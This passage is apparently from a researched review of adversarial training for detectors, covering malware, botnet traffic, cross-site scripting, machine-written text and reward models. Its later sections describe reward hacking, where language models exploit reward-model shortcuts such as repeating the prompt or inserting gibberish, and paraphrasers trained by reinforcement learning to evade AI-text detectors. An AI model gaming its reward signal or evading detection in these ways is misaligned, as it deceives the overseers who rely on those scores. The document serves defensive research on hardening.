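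They therefore tried to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Their system, ERDALT, combines EMBER's features so that no known edit lowers the combined values, then feeds these into a monotonic network. Its robustness is provable if each edit can change the features in only a limited number of ways and the training data contain all of them. With 1,033 altered programs, it reached an AUC of 93.0 percent, and 96.0 percent of programs withstood every attack. Gimenez and colleagues call it only empirically robust because the examples may not cover every edit. Adversarial training of ordinary boosted trees gave about the same robustness with an AUC of 97.6 percent.

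Capability drift can also void a proven guarantee. The guarantee holds only if attackers can't lower the hand-picked features, and Gimenez and colleagues assume an attacker without the source code. Even that attacker may be able to pack the program, which usually hides most of its imported functions. That single edit lowers one of the 40 features, which is enough to void the guarantee.

A similar proof would be possible against AutoRobust's agent, which can add system functions to a report but can't replace or remove them. A monotonic detector that used only the set of functions in a program would therefore resist every sequence of AutoRobust's edits, without an agent or any retraining. But it might be much less accurate, because it couldn't use file names or any sign that a program is harmless. The guarantee also wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the source code to use an equivalent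 function.

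## The cost in accuracy on clean inputs

Training a classifier to ignore file names lowers its accuracy on clean inputs only if nothing else in the input provides the same predictive information.

Suppose half of all programs are malware. A file-name cue, which attackers can change, matches the true label 95 percent of the time, and a behaviour cue, which they can't change, matches it 85 percent of the time. If the two cues make their errors independently within each class, the most accurate classifier follows the file name whenever they disagree, and classifies 95 percent of clean inputs correctly. But it catches no malware once malware authors choose names that look benign. Hardening moves the classifier to the behaviour cue, which gives 85 percent accuracy with or without renaming. This lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 10 percentage points. If the behaviour cue had also been 95 percent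 accurate, hardening would not have reduced clean accuracy.

The defender can also keep some use of the file name, by raising the alarm if either cue looks suspicious:

| Rule | Unaltered malware caught | Renamed malware caught | False alarms on harmless programs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the file name | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Follow the behaviour | 85% | 85% | 15% | 85% |
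| Alarm if either is suspicious | 99% | 85% | 19% | 90% |

The last rule recovers half of the lost accuracy and catches as much renamed malware as the behaviour rule. It beats the file-name rule overall once about 12 percent of malware is disguised. But it flags nearly one in five harmless programs, more than the behaviour rule does. Because accuracy can rise while false alarms get worse, accuracy alone is a poor measure of what a classifier loses through hardening.

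### What the theory predicts

In some situations, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple artificial data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9 percent of the time.

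Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. This moves the centre of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, so the average gives the wrong label 99.9 percent of the time. The strong feature hardly changes. The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If $p$ is 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95 percent, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

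The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to class A and whose weak features point to class B. Without an attacker, nearly all such inputs belong to B, and they make up 5 percent of B. An attacker can make 95 percent of A's inputs show the same pattern. Labelling these inputs "A" therefore lowers clean accuracy on B by 5 points and raises robust accuracy on A by 95 points, which is 19 times as much.

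More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. But the result holds only if the strong feature is imperfect and the attacker can shift all the weak features together and alter inputs of both classes. Malware authors don't disguise harmless programs as malware, so the bound doesn't carry over directly to malware detection. The rule that raises the alarm if either cue is suspicious takes advantage of the fact that only malware is disguised.

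Accuracy can fall even when the remaining features contain all the information the classifier needs. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied noiseless linear regression where the target depends only on the core (non-spurious) features. They assumed fewer training examples than features, and that training picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

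Here is a version of their simplest example. The target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+1.5z_2$, which adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, so the model ignores $z_2$. With $s$, they are 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, so the model predicts $2z_1+1.5z_2$, which is much closer to the target. The training example gives no information about the weight on $z_2$, and the spurious feature happened to move that weight in the right direction. If $s$ had been $z_1-1.5z_2$, removing it would have helped.

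Khani and Liang then removed spurious features from real classifiers, using only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples for each task. The worst-case column gives the original model's accuracy when an adversary sets the spurious feature:

| Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy with it | Worst case with it | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this celebrity wearing lipstick? | Earrings | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
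| Which digit is on the left? | The digit on the right | 92.7% | 47.3% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Is this comment toxic? | Words for identity groups | 90.1% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Changing the feature can't affect the models trained without it, so their worst-case accuracy is the same as their clean accuracy. They lost about 1 point of accuracy or less and avoided a drop of 15 to 45 points. In the digit task, the loss shrank as the training set grew. Self-training recovered some or all of the loss. In this method, the original model labels a large unlabelled collection, and a model without the spurious feature is trained on those labels as well as the original data. Antivirus companies have plenty of unlabelled programs, so they could try self-training too.

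Accuracy changed much more for some groups than it did on average. Without the earrings feature, accuracy rose from 33 to 59 percent for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95 to 84 percent for people who wore both. Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, two spurious features each have a weight of ⅔, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. A classifier that stops using file names might likewise rely more on a shortcut that the agent can't change.

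Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, and measuring clean accuracy can easily fail to reveal it. Moayeri and colleagues showed this effect using a linear model that assumes normally distributed inputs, separate core and spurious features, and an attacker who can change inputs only by a limited amount. In their simulations, a model that used all the features sometimes had a lower clean loss than one restricted to core features and sometimes a higher one, but it always degraded more when the researchers broke the spurious correlations.

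The same pattern appeared in photographs. Blur and noise leave the link between objects and backgrounds intact, and under these distortions, adversarially trained classifiers lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy. They lost more than that on photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. In another test, one adversarially trained network lost 18.9 percent of its accuracy when objects were given backgrounds from random classes instead of their own class, compared with 9.7 percent for its ordinary counterpart. The linear result doesn't directly apply to malware, because malware authors face different limits, but test programs from the same source as the training programs would likewise hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

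*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes to resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness by relying on features that cause the label, since these stay predictive when circumstances change. This would help a classifier cope with new kinds of harmless software, but it would help less against an attacker who can hide a causal feature.

### Two hardening studies that disagree

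AutoRobust did not appear to reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that clean accuracy went from 99.0 to 99.1 percent for the classifier that separates malware from harmless programs, and stayed at 98.8 percent for the version that identifies malware families.

McFadden and colleagues did find a cost when they hardened Android detectors with REPLICANT. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

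$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

It is 100 percent for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. The table gives the score on unaltered apps in the first month after the training period:

| Detector | Original | After REPLICANT training | After APG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
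| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

REPLICANT training lowered the mean score on clean inputs by 5.6 points, but nearly all of the drop came from three of the seven detectors: the linear SVM, SecSVM and DRMD. The other four lost an average of 0.7 points. The first two are linear models, which may explain their losses. If attackers can add a feature that usually marks harmless apps, a linear model can only reduce that feature's weight for every app, while a more flexible model can still use it in combination with other features. This doesn't explain the loss for DRMD, which uses neural networks.

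The accuracy a classifier loses does not reliably predict the robustness it gains. The random forest lost 1.5 points and had the lowest attack success rate of the seven classifiers, 1.9 percent. SecSVM lost 17.9 points, and REPLICANT still succeeded against it 8.9 percent of the time. The linear SVM lost only 1 point after APG training but remained almost completely vulnerable, so a small loss can mean that hardening changed very little.

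The two studies disagree partly because of the metric. About 10 percent of the Android apps are malware. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious, and makes as many false alarms as misses. An F1 score of 80.4 percent then means 196 of each, for an accuracy of 96.1 percent. At 74.8 percent, there are 252 of each, and accuracy is 95.0 percent. F1 falls by 5.6 points and accuracy by only 1.1, though that would still be a far larger loss of accuracy than AutoRobust's classifier showed.

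The data probably explain more. AutoRobust's malware came from three families, and system functions that the agent couldn't replace may be enough to identify them, as in the version of the two-cue example where behaviour is as accurate as the file name. The Android dataset contains 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, with an app labelled as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's scanners flag it. Even the original detectors scored only about 80 percent on these apps, so the detectors had less redundant information to fall back on. McFadden and colleagues also tested on apps from after the training period, while Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used held-back programs from the same collection.

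AutoRobust's retraining also gave the classifier 15 more rounds of training than the original had received. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that this explains the slight improvement, and that adversarial training can also prevent overfitting. The first explanation fits their results better, because the classifier trained on gradient-based changes also reached 99.1 percent, although that training hardly made it more robust. Training the original classifier for 15 more rounds on clean data alone would have been a useful control. The difference is tiny, at 0.1 percentage points, or five programs in a test set of 5,000.

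Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this on photographs and especially on handwritten digits, where the altered examples worked like additional training data. As they added more real examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than the ordinary ones. Hardening can therefore appear harmless to clean accuracy in a small study even when it would reduce it at full scale.

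Clean accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Magika, a model that identifies file types so that a malware detection system can process each file correctly. Adversarial training with up to 10 changed bytes per file lowered Magika's clean accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, and training with 15 lowered it to below 90 percent. The training helped against attacks that changed few bytes, but attacks that changed more still often succeeded.

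### Giving the classifier more to work with

If the loss in accuracy depends on how much information is left after hardening, a defender can reduce it by adding information that attackers can't exploit. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried this in *More Is Never Less* with monotonic detectors, which resist added content but can't use signs that an input is harmless. An earlier monotonic detector had lost about 13 percent of its detection rate.

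Herzog and colleagues noticed that Android detectors also discard most of their available input, because the usual list of 10,000 features covers a median of only 28 percent of the text strings that describe an app. A list fixed at training time also becomes outdated, since 85 percent of the distinct strings in the later test data never occurred in the training year.

The detector MalSets uses a general language model to convert every string in an app into numbers, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of known strings. A small network then turns these numbers into a set of signals, and MalSets keeps the highest value of each signal found anywhere in the app. If a suspicious web address gives a signal of 0.9, adding a hundred harmless strings with values around 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9. In a detector that adds up positive and negative evidence, those strings could cancel out the suspicious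 address. The final score is a weighted sum of the maxima, with no negative weights, so adding strings can't lower it.

None of the five attacks got any malware past MalSets, which performed as well on clean data as the best existing detectors. Its robustness comes from the detector's structure, which has to ignore some evidence, but a richer description of each app makes up for that loss. The guarantee covers only additions to an app. Herzog and colleagues did not study removal or obfuscation, such as encrypting a web address.

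### What happens over three years

A detector that isn't updated for new apps gets worse as software changes, even if nobody attacks it. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve of monthly F1 scores, which is roughly their average. The original detectors scored 26.7 percent over three years, compared with 80.4 percent in the first month. Ageing therefore lowered their performance by nearly ten times as much as hardening had.

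The REPLICANT-hardened detectors scored slightly higher over the same period, at 29.5 percent. Four of the seven improved, including SecSVM, which rose from 24.7 to 32.2 percent despite its large initial loss. HCC, DRMD and the linear SVM got worse. McFadden and colleagues think the altered apps gave the detectors a wider range of malware to learn from, which helped them recognise later malware.

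Another possibility is that hardened detectors raise more alarms. This would lower their F1 scores relative to the original detector at first, when the original works well, and raise them later, when it misses most malware. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious. A detector that catches 16 of them and raises 4 false alarms has an F1 score of 26.7 percent. One that catches 30 and raises 73 false alarms scores 29.6 percent, but few operators would prefer it. The F1 averages don't show which of the two explanations is right, and neither detector would be much use with scores this low.

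Regular updates matter far more. In active learning, the classifier picks out the new examples it is least certain about, and an analyst labels them for retraining. This is how McFadden and colleagues chose the 400 apps for each monthly update. They call the version that also adds new evasions robust active learning:

| Detectors | F1 over time | Success of agents trained with full access | Success of agents trained on a surrogate |
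|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Original, monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, updates with new evasions | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates restored most of the hardened detectors' accuracy but reduced their robustness. Adding new evasions to the updates preserved both, and accuracy was then 0.8 points below the best clean result, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This approach requires one round of agent training and attacks every month.

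The attack success rates in this table seem to greatly understate the risk, because the agents never adapted to the updated detectors. Newly trained agents succeeded against hardened detectors 9.9 percent of the time, about a hundred times the 0.1 percent reported here. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that robust active learning would stop an attacker who also retrains every month and could start using new kinds of edit.

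In one experiment, Herzog and colleagues replaced every malicious app in the monthly training data with a version that their attacker had disguised. This kind of update is more realistic, because much of the new malware that real defenders collect may already have been altered to evade them. MalSets had the highest F1 score of all the detectors under these conditions.

### Measuring false alarms

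For an operator, the most important drawback of hardening is usually more false alarms. Suppose an antivirus product scans a million programs, 1,000 of them malicious, and catches 99 percent of the malware. If it flags 0.1 percent of harmless programs, it raises 999 false alarms and 990 correct ones. If hardening increases the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, it raises 9,990 false alarms and just one alarm in eleven is correct, although accuracy falls only from 99.9 to 99.0 percent.

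Hardening a malware classifier could easily raise its false positive rate. The reinforcement learning agent makes malware look more like harmless software, and retraining teaches the classifier to flag the modified malware. The classifier may then also flag harmless programs that it used to clear because of the features the agent imitated.

AutoRobust's accuracy figures don't rule out a rise in false alarms. About a third of its programs were harmless. If the test set had the same mixture, the false-alarm rate could have risen from 0 to 2.7 percent while accuracy improved from 99.0 to 99.1 percent. This would happen if every error was missed malware before hardening and a false alarm afterward. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate separately, and the F1 scores that McFadden and colleagues use for clean performance combine false alarms with missed malware.

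Some related studies report errors more fully. Herzog and colleagues give false-alarm and miss rates alongside F1. Jurečková and colleagues include precision, which falls when false alarms increase, but half of the programs in their data are malicious. On such data, a detector that catches 99 percent of malware and flags 1 percent of harmless programs has a precision of 99 percent. Its precision would be only 9 percent if one program in a thousand were malicious. An operator would therefore have to recalculate precision for the proportion of malware among its own programs.

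Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) give the clearest comparison, in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, because they held the false-alarm rate fixed. They hardened a Windows detector that adapts to new malware by combining old labelled programs with a few recent ones. The attack, MalGuise, reroutes function calls through added code without changing what the program does. They measured how much unaltered malware the detector still caught at each of three false-alarm rates.

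Training on altered versions of the recent malware alone reduced the attack's success rate from 13 to 5.1 percent and hardly affected clean detection. Altering the old malware too brought the rate down to 3.2 percent, but malware detection dropped by 32 to 44 percent, and training took about 77 times as long. Comparing only attack success rates would have favoured the second detector, even though it detects much less malware.

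Before replacing a classifier, an operator can run the same test by setting the alarm thresholds of the old and hardened versions so that each flags, say, 0.1 percent of harmless programs, then comparing how much unaltered malware they catch. The harmless programs should come from the operator's own customers, since a public collection may lack the unusual software that causes most false alarms. Khani and Liang's results are a reason to also break down the false alarms by type of program. The average rate could stay stable while the rate for packed installers or software from small developers rises sharply, and each monthly update could change which programs are affected.

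## The same loop on text, network traffic and reward models

The same loop can be used on inputs other than programs. The defender needs an agent that can change the input and a way to check that the changed input still belongs to its original class. The check varies more than the agent between network traffic, web requests, prose and language model answers.

### Botnet traffic

Botnet detectors usually read flows, which are short summaries of individual connections that include duration, ports, and byte and packet counts. In *Deep Reinforcement Adversarial Learning against Botnet Evasion Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020) let an agent raise a malicious flow's duration, bytes sent, bytes received or number of packets by one or two units at a time. The agent also updated features that depend on these, such as bytes per second. A botnet's owner could cause such changes with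 short delays or junk data, but the researchers changed only the numbers, without generating real traffic.

They trained agents with two algorithms, Sarsa and a version of deep Q-learning that corrects the original's tendency to overestimate some moves. With up to 80 attempts per flow, the agents got 91 to 99 percent of flows past the detectors, depending on the detector and the data. An earlier attack by the same group, which raised the same features by fixed amounts, had averaged 35 to 40 percent.

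The researchers then retrained each detector once on the agents' flows. The table shows the share of altered flows that the detectors caught, with as many altered flows in the training data as original malicious ones:

| Detector and data set | Agent's flows, before | Agent's flows, after | Other increments, before | Other increments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, CTU | 6.5% | 96.5% | 25.3% | 67.7% |
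| Random forest, BOTNET | 59.1% | 96.4% | 52.6% | 85.1% |
| Neural network, CTU | 45.6% | 93.3% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Neural network, BOTNET | 9.7% | 92.4% | 40.8% | 71.9% |

The "agent's flows" had evaded the original detectors, so these columns don't show how well a new agent could evade the hardened ones. The last two columns are more informative. They show a test in which the researchers raised the same four features by other fixed amounts, such as 3.5 or 20 extra seconds. The researchers call this an unforeseen attack, but it differs only slightly from the training attack, and the hardened detectors still missed 15 to 32 percent of the flows.

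The agent's evasions were most useful in small numbers. After training with only 1 percent of the altered flows, the random forest for CTU caught 71.7 percent of the unforeseen attacks, compared with 39.6 percent with the same share of hand-made examples. When all the examples were added, the hand-made ones did better for three of the four detectors, probably because they closely resembled the test data.

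Hardening increased the random forest's false alarms on unaltered BOTNET traffic. Its precision fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent while its recall stayed at 99.8 percent, which means roughly 800 false alarms instead of 200 for every 100,000 malicious flows. The increase would probably be larger on a real network, which has far more harmless traffic than the 20 harmless flows per malicious one in these data. Apruzzese and colleagues nonetheless conclude that hardening did not reduce performance on unaltered traffic, and the F1 scores hardly moved.

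### Which features a traffic agent should test

*Bias in the Shadows* suggests that an agent limited to those four features would miss the most serious shortcuts. The study examined 19 public collections of encrypted traffic and ranked the fields in each packet by how much they reveal about the label. It then sorted the suspicious ones into three groups:

| Fields | Why a classifier shouldn't rely on them |
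|---|---|
| Addresses, ports and server names | Researchers often use them to assign the labels in the first place |
| Sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps | They count up from a starting value, so packets from one session share their leading digits |
| Window size, time to live and checksums | They mostly reflect network conditions, the route or other bytes in the packet |

Window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, shows the problem with the last group. The same applications produced very different window sizes on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets, while packet lengths hardly changed.

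The researchers hid fields and measured accuracy again to see which ones the classifiers used. Randomising addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of the neural network NetMamba on all six datasets tested, for example from 88.5 to 78.2 percent on one VPN dataset. Other fields mattered only to some models. On another VPN dataset, replacing sequence and acknowledgment numbers with zeros lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and a decision tree's by only 1.4.

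The detectors that Apruzzese and colleagues hardened had a similar gap. The destination port type was among the five most important features for one random forest, but the agent couldn't change it. A botnet's owner often can, because they run the control server. A better capability set would therefore include ports, addresses and server names wherever the detector uses them. The defender may still have reason to keep these fields, since *Bias in the Shadows* points out that a server name may be a valid clue for identifying an application but a fragile one for detecting malware.

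*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Botnet Detection* (2022) describes a later agent that also edits feature vectors, within bounds meant to keep the traffic's behavior the same. Such bounds rest on assumptions about real traffic, and nobody checks whether each altered flow still behaves as it did. Web attacks allow a better test of whether behavior survives the changes.

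### Web attacks: checking every evasion

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include a malicious script, which then runs in a visitor's browser. Detectors look for these scripts in the text of web requests. Researchers have hardened the detectors by repeatedly having an agent alter malicious requests to evade detection and then retraining the detector, but this works only if the altered requests are still attacks.

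*Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues, 2025) replicates an earlier agent and adds an automatic check. The check inserts the request into a test page and counts it as an attack if it changes the page's structure.

The replicated agent evaded three detectors at least 98 percent of the time, and about 93 percent of its evasions still passed the check. But before classifying a request, the detectors replace every word and symbol outside the most common tenth in the training data with the word "None". After this step, at most 7 percent of the evasions still passed the check. Nearly half of the detectors' input for the evasions was "None", compared with about 6 percent for unaltered attacks.

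The agent had found a real weakness, since the requests worked and the detectors let them through. But it found the same weakness nearly every time, and a defender could fix it by rejecting requests with too many unknown symbols. Retraining on these evasions would probably have made the detectors treat unknown symbols as a sign of an attack, causing false alarms on harmless requests with unusual words.

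Pasini and colleagues then penalized the agent two points whenever its request no longer passed the check after preprocessing. The agent still evaded the detectors 97 to 98 percent of the time, and the share of attacks that failed the check fell to about 0.1 percent or less. The detectors therefore had other weaknesses, which the easy trick had hidden. The study did not then retrain the detectors, so it doesn't show how many of these weaknesses hardening would remove.

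### Machine-written text

A defender can check whether two versions of a program behave the same way by running them and comparing their logs, but whether two versions of a paragraph mean the same thing depends on readers' judgment. Asking people is too slow for thousands of examples, so researchers often use a language model to compare meanings. An agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes too. Changing even one word can shift the meaning, as when the synonym attack in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues replaced "poorly" with "faintly".

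How much a change in meaning matters depends on the label. An edit that changes the meaning of a negative review can make it neutral, but machine-written text is still machine-written after its meaning changes. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) could therefore train a detector of machine-written text without checking meanings.

Training started with 160,000 web documents, assumed to be human-written. A language model wrote its own continuation of each document's opening, and a second model, the paraphraser, rewrote these machine texts. The paraphraser's reward was the detector's estimated probability that a person had written the result. The detector then trained on the human, machine and paraphrased texts. The paraphraser and detector took turns training until the detector stopped improving on separate test data.

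This differs from AutoRobust in two ways that could weaken the result. The same paraphraser keeps learning throughout, whereas AutoRobust attacks the detector with a new agent each round. The training also discards each batch of rewritten texts after use, so the detector may stop catching old evasions.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on texts from eight language models. The table gives the average AUC, for which guessing would give 50 percent:

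| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 85.6% | 92.2% | 85.7% |
| Log rank, which measures how predictable each word is | 90.4% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| Entropy, which measures a language model's uncertainty at each word | 47.2% | 82.0% | 65.1% |

Log rank was the best detector on the original texts, but it did worse than guessing after they were rewritten. RADAR scored about 5 points lower on the original texts but stayed accurate when they were rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in its training. The lower score on original texts may be partly avoidable, because giving machine texts slightly more weight in training improved one version of RADAR on both original and rewritten texts.

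Unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, later attackers were designed to evade detectors. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores greatly reduced RADAR's detection rate, and that guidance from one detector also worked against others. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser against several newer detectors. At thresholds that flagged 1 percent of human texts, the detectors caught an average of only 2.4 percent of its output. The training enforced some similarity of meaning, but the paper claims only "nontrivial semantic overlap" with the originals, which is a much weaker standard than preserving their meaning.

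Authorship also creates the opposite problem, in which a text keeps its meaning but changes class. If a machine rewrites a student's essay, it keeps the student's ideas but replaces the wording. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how much of the original author's style survives this by having a model paraphrase 100 human and 100 machine documents five times each. The AUC of the detector Fast-DetectGPT fell from 95 percent on the originals to 81 percent on the paraphrases, because the model had replaced much of each author's style with its own.

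For malware, the defender can edit harmless programs too, so that traces of editing don't predict the label. This doesn't work for detecting machine-written text, because a human text that a machine has rewritten can't simply keep the label "human". The detector will learn the patterns that the paraphraser leaves, which are real evidence of machine writing but don't help much against a paraphraser that leaves different ones.

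### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The language model learns to produce answers that score highly, so if the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model learns to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a kind of evasion without a human attacker, because ordinary training searches for whatever raises the score.

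In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly. These answers are informative because their high scores must come from something other than quality, whereas a good answer may score highly because the model recognised its quality. The agent can write anything instead of choosing from a list of permitted edits, so the hard part is deciding which answers are poor.

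They left this decision to a second reward model. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the other one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the agent's reward is

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Answers below this threshold always earn less than answers above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the first. Some invented scores, with $\lambda=10$ and $T(x)=0$, show the effect:

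| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.5 |
| Poor, but the first model likes it | 0.8 | −2.0 | 20.8 |
| Poor, but both models like it | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Poor, and neither model likes it | −1.0 | −2.0 | Below all the others |

Disagreement between reward models is a good sign of a poor answer only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting where a third model defined the true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the agent's answers, so they kept only answers with far more disagreement than usual.

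The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare the agent's answers with ordinary ones. The four agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100 percent of pairs for one model, 83 percent for another and 79 percent for the third. The agent found a different shortcut in each model. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

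The researchers paired each of the agent's answers with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. If the human comparisons are a guide, up to a fifth of the added pairs could have had wrong or doubtful labels. That would be a high share for malware data, but it evidently didn't ruin the training here.

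The hardened reward models were smaller than the three leading ones. Language models trained with them kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Performance was best with about 1,000 of the agent's answers and fell with more, perhaps because the answers were too similar to each other.

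The main limitation, shown in the third row of the table of invented scores, is that the agent loses points for exploiting a weakness both reward models have, so it learns to avoid the shortcuts that reward models share. Those shortcuts may be the most important ones, because reward models often learn from similar data. The attacks carried over weakly or not at all from one leading reward model to another. This suggests that many of them exploited quirks of a single model, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found in image classifiers, rather than features of the human data.

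*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models. Language models trained with these reward models drifted less from their starting point, and other language models preferred their answers. But those judges may share some of the reward models' shortcuts. For one reward model that Bukharin and colleagues tested, people rated the agent's answers worse in 83 percent of pairs, while a language model judge did so in only 24 percent.

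### Naming the shortcut first

When an agent writes whole answers, researchers can't tell which feature earned the score, because they have no original answer that differs from the agent's in one known way. *UNMASK* starts from a named pattern instead and needs no agent.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One such pattern might be "the second sentence contains 'never'". The software keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. For the causal test, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a different language model checks the result. If $x'$ is the rewritten version of $x$ and $y$ is the label that the pattern predicts, the software measures

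$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

A clear drop, averaged over many examples, shows that the classifier relied on the pattern or on something the edit removed along with it.

The main test used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the label, a classifier called BERT used nine and a newer one called RoBERTa used six. Neither classifier used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

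The researchers then retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns. The best method raised accuracy from 52 to 65 percent on HANS, a test in which shared words are often misleading. Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 1.2 points.

*UNMASK* can find shortcuts that no attacker would exploit, and it reports them in words. But it finds only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a simple test. It would probably never have proposed gibberish in the middle of a long answer, which an agent can find by chance. The causal test also depends on edits that preserve the label, and a check of 100 accepted edits found six that didn't.

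The two methods could help each other with reward models. *UNMASK* applied the first half of its method to human preference data and found that length and formatting often predicted which answer was rejected, and that some preferred mathematics answers opened in a teacherly tone. It didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns. If several do, the agent of Bukharin and colleagues would tend to miss them, but a causal test would not. A defender could also check the agent's answers for the *UNMASK* patterns to see what those answers have in common.

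### When the loop can work

The defender needs to know the true label of each altered input without asking a person every time. A test page can show whether an altered web attack still works, and the label of machine-written text depends only on who wrote it. For reward models, the defender has only another model's labels, which work for extreme cases but are wrong when both models make the same mistake. If most labels would be guesses, retraining could do more harm than good.

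The agent must also be able to change what a real adversary can change, and the defender must notice when the agent keeps exploiting the same weakness. The botnet agent could change only four basic features of a flow. The agent attacking web detectors could choose from a long list of edits, but it still found mostly one weakness until the researchers penalised it for this. Each attack must also use few resources, because the agent needs thousands of attempts, and more in later rounds than in early ones.

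Finally, some feature of the input must still predict the label after the shortcuts are gone. Malware still has to do its damage, and a botnet still has to contact its owner, but machine-written text has no comparable feature that it must keep. Hu and colleagues describe a dispute in which one group argued that detection must get harder as machine text comes to resemble human text, and another proved that detection remains possible unless the two are exactly alike. Even if the second group is right, a detector may need more text as the two become more similar, and a student's essay may be too short.
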